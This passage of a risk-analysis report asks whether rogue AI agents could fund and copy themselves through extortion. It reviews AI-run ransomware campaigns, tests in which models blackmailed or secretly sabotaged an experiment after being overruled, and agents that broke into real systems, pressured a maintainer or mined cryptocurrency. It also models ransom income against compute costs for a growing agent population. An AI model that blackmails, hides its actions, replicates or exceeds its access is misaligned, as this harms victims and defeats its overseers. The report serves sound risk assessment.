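Others objected that this left out the person responsible. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who points out that Sysdig named the human operator JadePuffer and that others then applied the name to the AI. Walton thinks the operator was an amateur who let the model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key or the ransom note had a usable payment address. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human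 Help* (2026) likewise concludes that ransomware has not become fully autonomous.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened. The agent was autonomous in the sense that nobody guided it through the technical steps, but it wasn't rogue, because it was working for a person. Walton's reading also suggests that the agent had enough technical skill to make up for an unskilled operator, but that nobody, human or AI, checked whether the scheme could make money. Checking that is much easier than breaking in, so I don't expect this oversight to protect victims for long.

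### Choosing targets and attacking hundreds at once

A person gave JadePuffer's agent its victim, but agents have also looked for victims themselves. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) summarises a case published in July 2026 by Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team. A Chinese-speaking operator sent an agent one instruction through a messaging app. The agent then searched the internet for vulnerable systems. It judged that too few installations of one kind of software were exploitable, so it switched to another.

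The agent tried more than 460 targets and broke into none of them. The operator attacked all three confirmed victims by hand. If the agent's attempts had been independent, zero successes would put its success rate below about 0.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the attempts failed for closely related reasons, mainly because the targets required a login that the agent couldn't get past. Unit 42 thought the agent had come close and would have broken into systems with weaker default settings. The failures are therefore better evidence about those systems than about what the agent could do elsewhere.

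The operator used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the attacks. The operator had also set up agents from American companies but didn't use them in the attacks, probably because of their safeguards. OpenAI confirmed that its models had refused requests and that it had disabled a linked account. Refusals by one developer's model therefore do little to stop an attacker who can switch to another capable model that complies.

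A much more successful campaign began on 31 August 2026 against PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that a probably Russian-speaking attacker had directed hundreds of AI agents, again using a DeepSeek model. The agents broke into 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours. Once the main campaign started, the agents got into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

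The attacker broke into print servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3 percent of those identified. GreyNoise had seen no extortion as of its last observation and thought the attacker might sell the access. At several victims, days passed between the first break-in and full control because the attacker hadn't followed up. When the attacker did follow up successfully, gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes. The main bottleneck was probably human attention, which an agent acting for itself wouldn't have had to wait for.

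The agents also strayed from their instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but about 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries. GreyNoise couldn't explain why. Criminals in some countries avoid local victims to stay out of trouble with their own police, so a mistake like this could draw police attention to the person running the agents. This is still far from an agent escaping that person's control.

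GuidePoint, a security company that negotiates for ransomware victims, concludes from such campaigns that "risk models that assume attacker effort is a limiting factor should be revisited", as reported by Hinton (2026) in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*. Many small organisations used to be safe because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time, and GuidePoint expects them to suffer losses more often as agents take over parts of the attackers' work. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 PaperCut servers, probably because of who buys the software rather than whom the attacker preferred.

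GuidePoint's argument seems right for break-ins but is less certain for extortion as a whole, because somebody still has to negotiate with each victim, collect the money and deliver what was promised.

### Models that chose blackmail in tests

In all of these cases, a person had the idea of attacking somebody. The main evidence that a model might turn to extortion on its own comes from experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. As *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the set-up, the researchers gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company, which showed that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. The model could then threaten to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off.

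Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Willison quotes Anthropic's broader finding from 16 models that models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

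These were demands for a concession, and the scenario removed the usual obstacles to making one. The researchers had given the model a damaging secret about the very person who could grant what it wanted, and had left it few other ways to get it. The model took this opportunity 96 percent of the time, but similar opportunities are probably very rare in real deployments.

Critics also object that the models may have recognised the scenario as artificial. In one version of the 2025 experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an unconvincing scenario could make the measured rate too low. But the comparison doesn't establish that suspecting a test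 changed the model's behaviour, because something else might have influenced both its stated belief and its decision to blackmail or refrain.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model couldn't take actions, so it gave little guidance about what to do as an agent.

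This partly supports the critics, since the model wasn't revealing a settled desire to survive. But a real company can also have an affair, an impending shutdown and an AI with access to email, and a model that mistook these for the start of a thriller would do the same damage as one that wanted to stay running.

### Newer models

Anthropic has since reduced blackmail in this test to almost nothing. The Jerusalem Post reports that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have achieved perfect scores. How they got there affects how much the scores mean, and Kutasov and colleagues compared several methods on older models:

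- Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in the tests barely helped. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, one of them the blackmail test, fell from 22 to 15 percent.
- When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.
- Conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked about as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. These conversations look very different from the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.
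- Documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate in a separate experiment from 65 to 19 percent.

A low blackmail rate can be misleading if developers trained the model on situations close to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and blackmailed at a rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

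Models from several companies still act against their users in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 14 newer models from six developers. In one simulation, an AI research agent objected to an experiment and the people in charge overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Many other models interfered without permission but told the team what they had done, except in one run where the model hid it.

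The researchers searched for scenarios that produce failures and adjusted this one to particular models, so the figures are a poor guide to which model is safest. But the results do show that a model can hide its actions from its users while pursuing an aim nobody gave it, and a rogue agent would also have to hide its actions. Improvements to Claude do little to reduce the risk from models whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads one can train the safeguards out of it.

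### Agents acting without instruction

A few real incidents come closer to unprompted coercion. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which submitted a change to a widely used free software package. When a volunteer who maintains the software rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

The attack was badly designed as extortion because the agent did the damage before the maintainer had a chance to give in. Accepting the change would then have spared him little except possible further attacks. A threat to publish would have given him more reason to comply. Unlike in the laboratory tests, however, the agent found a real person who stood in its way, researched him and chose to put pressure on him.

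During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given it internet access. It reported no resulting harm. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. This counts against the view that models do such things only because they think nobody real is involved.

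In July 2026 an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

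None of these agents was trying to escape its developer or make money. They took an assigned task too far, as in most of the breaches that Axios examined. Why they broke in hardly matters to the people whose systems they entered, but it matters a good deal to the question of rogue agents, because an agent that breaks into a company to finish a test has no use for the company's money and stops when the test ends.

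An agent at the Chinese technology company Alibaba sought resources more directly. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, reports that during training the agent diverted some of its available processors to mining cryptocurrency, which earns coins in return for computation. Its tasks did not require this, and the developers found out after a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They consider the behaviour a side effect of training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks with software tools.

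People often cite this incident as evidence that agents will seek money. It is relevant to instrumental convergence, but the agent was working on machines that its developers controlled and could switch off. It was also turning compute into money, whereas an agent using extortion to gain resources would be getting money to spend on things like compute. An agent that mainly wanted to keep running would usually do better to run copies of itself on stolen processors than to use them for mining. A self-spreading AI worm could do this and so avoid needing income.

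### Copying and self-funding

Tests of self-replication have become more realistic since 2025. Researchers disagreed early on partly because they counted different things as replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems tested could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. But the researchers told the systems to replicate and gave them software for carrying out commands and access to the model's files. Under those conditions, a system needs some skill with computers to start another copy, but it doesn't need to be able to get into a protected machine or pay for one.

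The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published the same spring, breaks replication into 20 families of tasks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of them, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model needs to succeed only about 7 percent of the time to score 50 percent, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. A 7 percent success rate may be enough for an agent that can retry freely, but it is much too low for a step where one failure alerts the victim or gets an account closed.

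In early 2025, models tested in RepliBench could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of poorly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some sellers require and to set up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are most useful for showing which steps were hardest.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* tested whether models tend to copy themselves, as well as whether they can. It gave 21 models realistic work, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, and rated more than half as prone to uncontrolled copying under pressure. An agent that starts too many copies to handle a surge in traffic is doing its job badly rather than trying to survive, but a developer who lets an agent start new servers might not notice the difference at first.

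The Palisade tests are the strongest evidence that AI agents can copy themselves, and the copies in those tests made further copies. The tests also meet the stricter standard in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. But the researchers chose vulnerable machines and told the agent to replicate, so the tests don't show how long copies would last on real networks, where owners notice slow machines and unusual traffic.

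There is less evidence that AI agents can pay for their copies. The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe earned real money, but it used a developer's set-up and depended on accounts and payment arrangements that a rogue agent might not be able to get. No published test has had an agent earn money, rent its own machines and replace copies that someone has shut down, all without help.

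### The evidence for each step

| Step | Best evidence so far | Who was in control | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to extort | Blackmail in the 2025 tests; the MJ Rathbun attack | Researchers; the agent's owner, at least nominally | An agent with no principal making a real demand for its own benefit |
| Gaining leverage | The 17 victims in Anthropic's 2025 case; JadePuffer; PaperCut | Criminals | The same work without a person to choose the aim and supply the servers |
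| Getting the victim to pay | None public for a demand made by a rogue agent | — | A victim who paid one |
| Keeping the money | None; JadePuffer's payment address was probably a stranger's | A criminal | An agent receiving a ransom in a wallet that it alone controls |
| Turning money into compute | Renting servers in RepliBench | Researchers | An agent doing this with a ransom, outside a test |
| Running and copying itself | Chains of working copies in the Palisade tests | Researchers | Copies that survive for long on real networks |
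| Repeating the process | About $200 in a week from blog posts | A developer | A full cycle in which one ransom pays for the next attack |

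## What extortion earns and how much computing it would buy

Human extortionists collect several hundred million dollars a year, enough for a rogue agent to rent a lot of processors. But their total income has stopped growing, even though the number of attacks has kept rising.

### What extortionists collect

Ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* by Chainalysis (2026), a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. This is 8 percent below its current estimate of $892 million for 2024, but its estimates grow as it links more wallets to gangs. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and that Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to rise to about $900 million. Income was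 therefore roughly flat. The number of victims that gangs claimed on their leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen data, rose by 50 percent in 2025.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) makes a separate count, based on the reports that banks and other financial firms file about suspicious transactions. The figures below come from its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025).

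| Year | Incidents | Total payments | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,206 | about $620 million | $124,097 |
| 2023 | 1,512 | about $1.1 billion | $175,000 |
| 2024 | 1,476 | about $734 million | $155,257 |

The 2022 total is calculated from the 77 percent rise that FinCEN reports for 2023. The annual totals are approximate, since the three years add up to about $2.45 billion, while FinCEN puts the whole period at "more than $2.1 billion". According to Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), they presumably understate the problem, because firms don't report every payment. But FinCEN also counts attempted payments, which could make the totals too high.

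FinCEN's total for 2024 is 82 percent of Chainalysis's worldwide total. That share is surprisingly high, since only about 42 percent of the victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026 were American. American victims may pay more than others, and attempted payments may inflate FinCEN's figure, but Chainalysis has probably also missed many payments. If American victims paid 42 percent of the money, the worldwide total for 2024 would be about $1.75 billion.

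A few gangs take most of the ransom money. FinCEN identified 267 kinds of ransomware, and the ten that earned the most brought in about $1.5 billion over the three years. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, took about $395 million from 353 incidents. Phobos took only about $13 million from 202 incidents, with a median payment of $32,500. The 257 kinds outside the top ten averaged roughly $1 million a year each, and a new agent would probably start out among them.

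### How many victims pay

Coveware publishes quarterly figures from the extortion cases it handles. The table starts with figures from its *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) and includes the first quarter of 2026 from its *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026).

| Quarter | Victims who paid | Victims of data theft alone who paid | Average payment | Median payment |
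|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | about 20% | about 25% | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | – | $680,081 | $300,750 |
| Q2 2026 | under 20% | 15% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | slightly over 15% | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

Payment rates in these cases used to range between 25 and 35 percent, so they have fallen, but not dramatically. Coveware often argues that data theft alone pays badly, which seems right over the whole period. But in the last quarter of 2025, victims of data theft alone paid slightly more often than victims in general, which suggests that rates based on one quarter's cases are quite noisy.

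GuidePoint's sample is even smaller. Hinton reports that the firm handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026 and that just under 21 percent of the clients paid, compared with half of 18 clients a year earlier. That is about six payments, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 40 percent.

Two other sources give much higher rates. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. Of the victims whose data the attackers encrypted, 48 percent paid, about the same as in previous years. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's rates as 78.9 percent in 2022, 72.2 percent in 2023, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025.

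### Why the rates disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from which victims each source counts. Sophos's 48 percent is the payment rate among victims whose data was encrypted, which happened in 56 percent of the attacks in its survey. If no other victims paid, about 27 percent of all victims in the survey did, which is close to Coveware's rate. The true share is probably a little higher, because some victims pay to keep stolen data private even when nothing has been encrypted.

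Chainalysis appears to calculate the payment rate by comparing the payments it can trace with the number of victims listed on leak sites. That number is unreliable because gangs often remove victims who pay, and some gangs invent victims or copy them from other gangs' sites. The incident response company Arete told Chainalysis that reposted victims had skewed the 2025 counts. Even if as many victims had paid in 2025 as in 2024, a 50 percent rise in claimed victims would have cut the rate from 63.8 to about 43 percent. Much of the apparent drop in the rate may therefore come from gangs making less reliable claims.

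Companies like Coveware and GuidePoint know whether their own clients paid, but those clients aren't typical. GuidePoint's cases lean towards severe attacks, whose victims are more likely to consider paying. Coveware's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) describes its data as "not a representative market sample". The data leaves out victims who restore their files without help, or pay quickly and quietly.

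Payment sizes differ for similar reasons. The median payment was $59,556 in Chainalysis's 2025 data and $769,000 in Sophos's survey. Chainalysis can trace payments from very small victims, whereas even the "small" organisations in Sophos's survey have at least 100 employees. An agent that attacks whatever it can get into should expect payments closer to Chainalysis's median, and one that disrupts a mid-sized company might get Coveware's figure of $400,000.

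Blockchain totals are the best evidence of how much money extortion brings in, but incident response companies' cases are better evidence of how victims behave once negotiation is possible. A company that an agent has seriously disrupted seems to have about a 20 to 30 percent chance of paying.

### More attacks have not brought in more money

Attacks have increased, though by less than leak-site claims suggest. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Cowbell saw 45 percent more ransomware attacks in 2025, while the average ransom payment in its claims fell by about 44 percent between 2022 and 2025. GuidePoint's cases, though few, also increased while the total its clients paid fell. Its clients paid about $2.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 (nine payments averaging $240,000). A year later, with 61 percent more cases, they paid about $1.9 million (six payments averaging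 $321,000).

Payments did rise along with attacks in 2023, when incidents in FinCEN's data increased by 25 percent and payments by 77 percent. The total that victims will pay isn't fixed, and a few very large payments can raise it a lot. But since 2023 it hasn't risen with the number of attacks. Corsin Camichel, founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers appear to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

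The reason extortion income is flat matters more to a rogue agent than the trend itself, because it affects how much the agent would gain by running more copies. If victims have better backups, each copy earns less, but a second copy still earns as much as the first. If the cause is extortionists competing for the same payments, each new copy takes money from the others.

### Crowding

Extortionists may be running out of targets that are easy to break into, badly hurt by an attack and able to pay, but they are nowhere near running out of targets overall. Gangs listed a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. That is a tiny fraction of the world's companies.

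Pogorelec reports that 117 gangs claimed at least one victim that quarter, up from 91 in the quarter before. The ten most active gangs accounted for 49 percent of victims, down from 71 percent at the start of the year. Some gangs have also attacked each other. In September 2026, ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the leak site of another gang, Cl0p, and demanded a payment that would increase every 24 hours.

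The price of stolen access has also fallen. Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access to others. Their average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, which the crime prevention company Darkweb IQ attributes partly to AI tools and an oversupply of low-quality access. Traceable payments to these sellers came to about $14 million in 2025, compared with $820 million in ransoms. Because access to an ordinary company is already cheap, an agent that can break in for less saves only a few hundred dollars per victim. Full control of a large company's network still sells for much more.

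The clearest case of diminishing returns is the gang Cl0p, which has repeatedly used the same method. It buys a way to exploit an undisclosed flaw in software that many companies use to store or send files, steals data from as many of them as it can, and then extorts each one. Coveware estimates that about 25 percent of the victims paid after Cl0p's first campaign in 2021, which affected more than 100 organisations and probably earned it tens of millions of dollars. Close to 20 percent paid after the second, in early 2023, which affected 100 to 150. The third, later that year, exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit and affected between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations, but only about 2.5 percent paid. The third campaign therefore had twenty times as many victims as the second but produced only two or three times as many payments (50 to 75, compared with 20 to 30).

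Coveware recorded no payments after the fourth campaign, in 2024. It hesitates to name a single cause. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and the data in the fourth campaign wasn't very sensitive. But Cl0p's fifth campaign, in 2025, took sensitive business data from victims who mostly couldn't tell what had been stolen, and it still did very badly. GuidePoint hasn't confirmed any payments from a 2026 campaign in which Cl0p named about 71 victims.

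Cl0p was competing mainly with its own earlier campaigns, so this is evidence that victims learned rather than that there were too many gangs. The result for a rogue agent would be much the same. When hundreds of companies receive the same threat in the same week, their lawyers and negotiators share information, and advice given to one company soon reaches the others.

An increase in the number of gangs can reduce what each victim would gain by paying. Coveware reports that thieves often steal the same customer data more than once in a year. If another gang already holds a company's data, the company gains very little by paying a second gang to delete it, so the highest ransom worth paying falls towards zero.

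Copies of one agent would probably compete for the same victims more than human gangs do. They run on the same model, so they will tend to notice the same weaknesses, and several might demand money from one company. They could avoid this by dividing up the targets, but only if they can communicate and are willing to leave good victims to each other.

### Backups, distrust and police

Insurers and response companies most often cite better backups as the explanation. Sophos found that 66 percent of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover it, up 12 percentage points in a year. Yet about half still pay, as they have for years. The two groups add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent must have done both. They may have had incomplete backups or wanted to keep stolen data private. Backups seem to have had a clearer effect on the size of payments than on their number. Sophos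 put the median payment at $769,000, down from $1 million the year before.

A good backup protects its owner equally well from one attacker or a thousand. Backups therefore lower what every copy of an agent can earn, but they don't make the hundredth copy less profitable than the tenth. However, an increase in attacks may persuade more companies to invest in backups, which would gradually reduce the copies' earnings.

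Distrust has affected data-theft extortion the most. Victims and their advisers treat one extortionist's broken promise as evidence about extortionists in general. The more copies of an agent there are, the more likely one is to break a promise and lower the income of all the others.

The main evidence that police action reduces ransom payments comes from 2024. American and British police disrupted ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit two months later. In FinCEN's data, total payments then fell by a third while incidents fell by only 2 percent, and the average payment per incident dropped from about $730,000 to $500,000. This would fit if the police had removed two of the highest earners and smaller gangs had replaced their attacks but collected less money. Other things changed that year too, so the timing is at most weak evidence that police action caused the drop.

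Arrests can't deter an agent directly. But large, well-known gangs may earn more per attack because victims believe their threats and promises. If so, scattered copies of an agent would earn less per attack, like the small gangs that replaced the large ones. Copies that shared one well-known name might earn more, but they would give the police one obvious target.

Distrust is the explanation that best fits Cl0p's decline, while backups fit the smaller payments in surveys and insurance claims. Direct competition between gangs is harder to demonstrate, but it would matter much more if the number of extortionists grew tenfold.

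### What it costs to run an agent

The cost of running an agent depends mostly on the size of its model. The 122-billion-parameter model from the Palisade tests needs about 244 gigabytes for its weights alone, which fit on four of Nvidia's older 80-gigabyte A100 processors. A common type of server for large models has eight H100s with 640 gigabytes between them, which leaves plenty of room. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs eight H200s or newer B200s, unless the user compresses the weights further.

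*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks what cloud companies charge for processors. The table uses median hourly prices for November 2026 and assumes the agent rents the machine all year. The last two columns assume the agent loses 30 percent of each ransom to fees, freezing and seizure.

| Machine | Cost per year | Running time from a $59,556 ransom | Running time from a $400,000 ransom |
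|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s at $1.94 an hour each | $68,000 | 7 months | 4 years |
| Eight H100s at $3.92 | $275,000 | 8 weeks | 1 year |
| Eight H200s at $4.61 | $323,000 | 7 weeks | 10 months |
| Eight B200s at $7.99 | $560,000 | 4 weeks | 6 months |

A typical ransom from a mid-sized company pays for about a year on a server that can run a strong model, and a typical payment in Chainalysis's data pays for two months. A small model that fits on one gaming card costs about $4,200 a year to run, so even the smaller payment would cover almost ten years. The small model would be much worse at extortion, but it could keep an agent running cheaply between attacks.

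H200 prices in Sarı's index ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) gives list prices for an eight-H100 server of $55.04 an hour at Amazon and $88.49 at Google, or about $480,000 and $775,000 a year. Capacity that the cloud company can take back at any moment costs roughly half the normal rate. This might suit an agent that keeps copies elsewhere, but not one in the middle of a negotiation. An agent may also have to pay more than the median because it needs a seller that doesn't ask who it is.

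Buying a server is cheaper than renting one in the long run. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $400,000 to $500,000 for an eight-B200 server, which is less than a year's rent at the median price. But the buyer needs a building, a large power supply and somebody to take delivery, and an agent without human help has none of these.

Having the money doesn't guarantee a machine either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described processors as very hard to find for rent early that year. In November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 percent of H100 listings and 15 percent of B200 listings, though many of the others didn't state whether they were in stock. Ordinary customers with contracts and credit histories would probably get scarce machines first.

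One server can run many agents. The processors can read the model's weights once and use them for several agents' requests together, but each agent needs its own memory for the text it is working with. If that took 10 gigabytes per agent, about 40 agents would fit alongside the 122-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, at a cost of about $7,000 a year per agent. The 10 gigabytes is an assumption, and the real figure varies a lot with the model's design and the length of the task. The agents also slow down as more of them share the server.

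### How large could a population of agents become?

Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransomware income in 2025. If extortionists had lost 30 percent of that before they could spend it and used the rest to rent eight-H100 servers, they could have rented about 2,100 servers, or about 17,000 processors, for a year. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have well over a million processors running by the end of the year. The entire known ransomware market would therefore pay for less than 2 percent of that number, or less than 4 percent if the true market is twice as large as Chainalysis's count.

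An agent and its copies wouldn't capture the entire market. A tenth of it, about $82 million a year, would pay for about 1,700 processors. In FinCEN's data, only ALPHV and LockBit averaged that much a year. A business the size of Phobos would pay for about 11 servers.

Extortion would buy much too little computing to train a leading model, but enough to run many agents. At 40 agents per server, 11 servers would run more than 400, and a tenth of the market would pay for over 8,000. Extortion could probably fund a persistent nuisance, and perhaps a serious criminal organisation, but not a rival to the large AI companies.

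### When another copy pays for itself

A population of agents can keep growing on ransoms only while one more copy brings in more than it costs. Since many agents share a server, it is simplest to count servers. Let R(n) be the yearly income of n servers' worth of agents, after losses on the way, and let c be the yearly cost of one more server and the attacks that its agents carry out. Growth pays for itself as long as

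R(n + 1) − R(n) > c

The left side of the condition is the extra income from the last server, not the average income per server. For the first few servers, the condition looks easy to meet. An eight-H100 server costs $275,000 a year, which is what a $400,000 ransom leaves after losses. If one in five victims pays, the agents running on the server need to put five mid-sized companies under serious pressure each year to cover the rent, and about ten to pay for a second server as well. If the average payment is $59,556 and 28.8 percent of victims pay, they need about 23 victims a year to cover the rent on one server.

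But those are victims an agent has real leverage over, and they are much rarer than break-ins. The PaperCut attacker gained full control at only about 3 percent of the organisations its agents got into, though it hadn't yet followed up on many of those break-ins. At that rate, 23 victims would take about 750 break-ins.

Compute is only part of c. According to Coveware, finding one old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cost about $20,000. The flaw that Cl0p used in 2021 reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Human help also costs money. The Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15 percent of the ransom for access through a work computer. But an agent that does everything itself avoids many of the costs that Coveware says reduced the big gangs' profits, such as outside brokers, harassment by call centres and affiliates who wanted a larger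 cut.

Crowding changes the picture as the population grows. Suppose that total income after losses stays at $574 million a year, that human gangs together put in as much effort as 500 servers' worth of agents, and that everyone earns in proportion to effort. The 500 is invented. The first server then earns more than $1.1 million a year, about four times its rent. With n servers the agents earn

R(n) = 574 million × n / (n + 500)

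and each new server adds less than the one before, because part of its income comes out of the other servers' share. At about 520 servers, one more adds only its own rent of $275,000. The average server still earns about $560,000 at that point, so the business looks very profitable even though further growth no longer pays.

Copies that pool their money should stop at about 520 servers, where their combined profit is highest. If each copy keeps its own money, it has a reason to add another server as long as the average income exceeds the rent. The copies would then keep multiplying until the average income fell to the rent, at about 1,600 servers, which would leave them no profit to survive a bad month.

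In practice, human gangs would leave as their incomes fell, which would make room for more agents. Cheap attacks might also reach small companies that nobody has bothered to extort before, so total income from extortion could grow. But a surge in attacks would probably make victims more suspicious and governments more active, which could shrink the total. The evidence since 2023 supports a flat total more than a growing one, but it comes from a time when human gangs carried out nearly all the attacks.

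### Why averages mislead

An extortion business that meets the growth condition on average can still fail, because ransoms vary widely in size. The average payment Coveware recorded in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1.9 million, but the median was $150,000. The average included very large sums that a few law firms paid the Silent Ransom Group. Nine payments of $150,000 and one of about $17.5 million would produce the same average and median. An extortionist who collected five ransoms from such a market would have a 59 percent chance of not getting a large one.

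For most agents, then, the median predicts future income better than the average does. A $150,000 ransom leaves $105,000 after losses, enough to rent an eight-H100 server for about four and a half months. If the agents on that server extort one victim a month and one in five victims pays, there is a 41 percent chance that they will collect nothing in the next four months.

Pooling money would help a lot. Ten such servers with a common fund would extort ten victims a month, and the chance of a month without any payment would fall to about 11 percent. The chance of two such months in a row would be about 1 percent. But the servers would still depend on rare large payments, and anyone who seized the fund would stop all ten at once. A rogue agent could also save most of a large ransom instead of spending it on copies of itself. It would survive longer but grow more slowly.

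### Estimates of how much AI adds

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which supplied the expert views on ransom sizes in the opening section, tries to measure how much AI increases the harm from cyberattacks. It covers nine kinds of attack, including ransomware. For each, the researchers estimated four quantities, first without AI and then with it:

- how many attackers there are
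- how often each one attacks
- how likely an attack is to succeed
- how much damage a successful attack does

Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of the nine kinds of attack, and language models acting as experts supplied the rest. The researchers then linked these estimates to AI models' scores on two tests of hacking skill and simulated the combined effect many times.

The AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase, so AI seemed to raise both the number of attacks and their chance of success. The gains were largest for getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attacks than about the chance of success. The simulated experts generally expected smaller increases than the human experts did.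 The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Their models measure economic damage to victims, which can't be converted directly into attackers' income. If AI doubles the number of attacks and nothing else changes, the damage doubles, because even victims who refuse to pay have to rebuild their systems. In Sophos's survey, the average victim spent $1.7 million on recovery, not counting any ransom. Attackers' income, however, might not rise at all, as the flat totals of recent years suggest. Rogue agents competing for a fixed amount of ransom money could therefore do increasing damage without earning enough to add computing power.

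## Where the money can be stopped between ransom and rented machines

The running times in the previous section assume that an agent can spend most of each ransom. But a ransom passes through systems run by other people before it pays for a server, and several of those people can trace it, freeze it or refuse it.

Extortionists almost always demand cryptocurrency, according to *Countering Ransomware Financing* (2023) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger, which lists addresses rather than names. Whoever has an address's private key (in effect a password) can move the coins held there. Investigators can therefore often see where a ransom went without knowing who has it.

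### The Colonial Pipeline ransom

In May 2021 the DarkSide ransomware gang broke into the network of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. Colonial shut down parts of its infrastructure, paid about 75 bitcoin and quickly told the FBI. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* describes how investigators followed the coins through several transfers on the Bitcoin ledger until 63.7 of them reached a single address. The FBI had the private key to that address, though the department didn't say how it got the key, and a judge authorised the seizure about a month after the payment.

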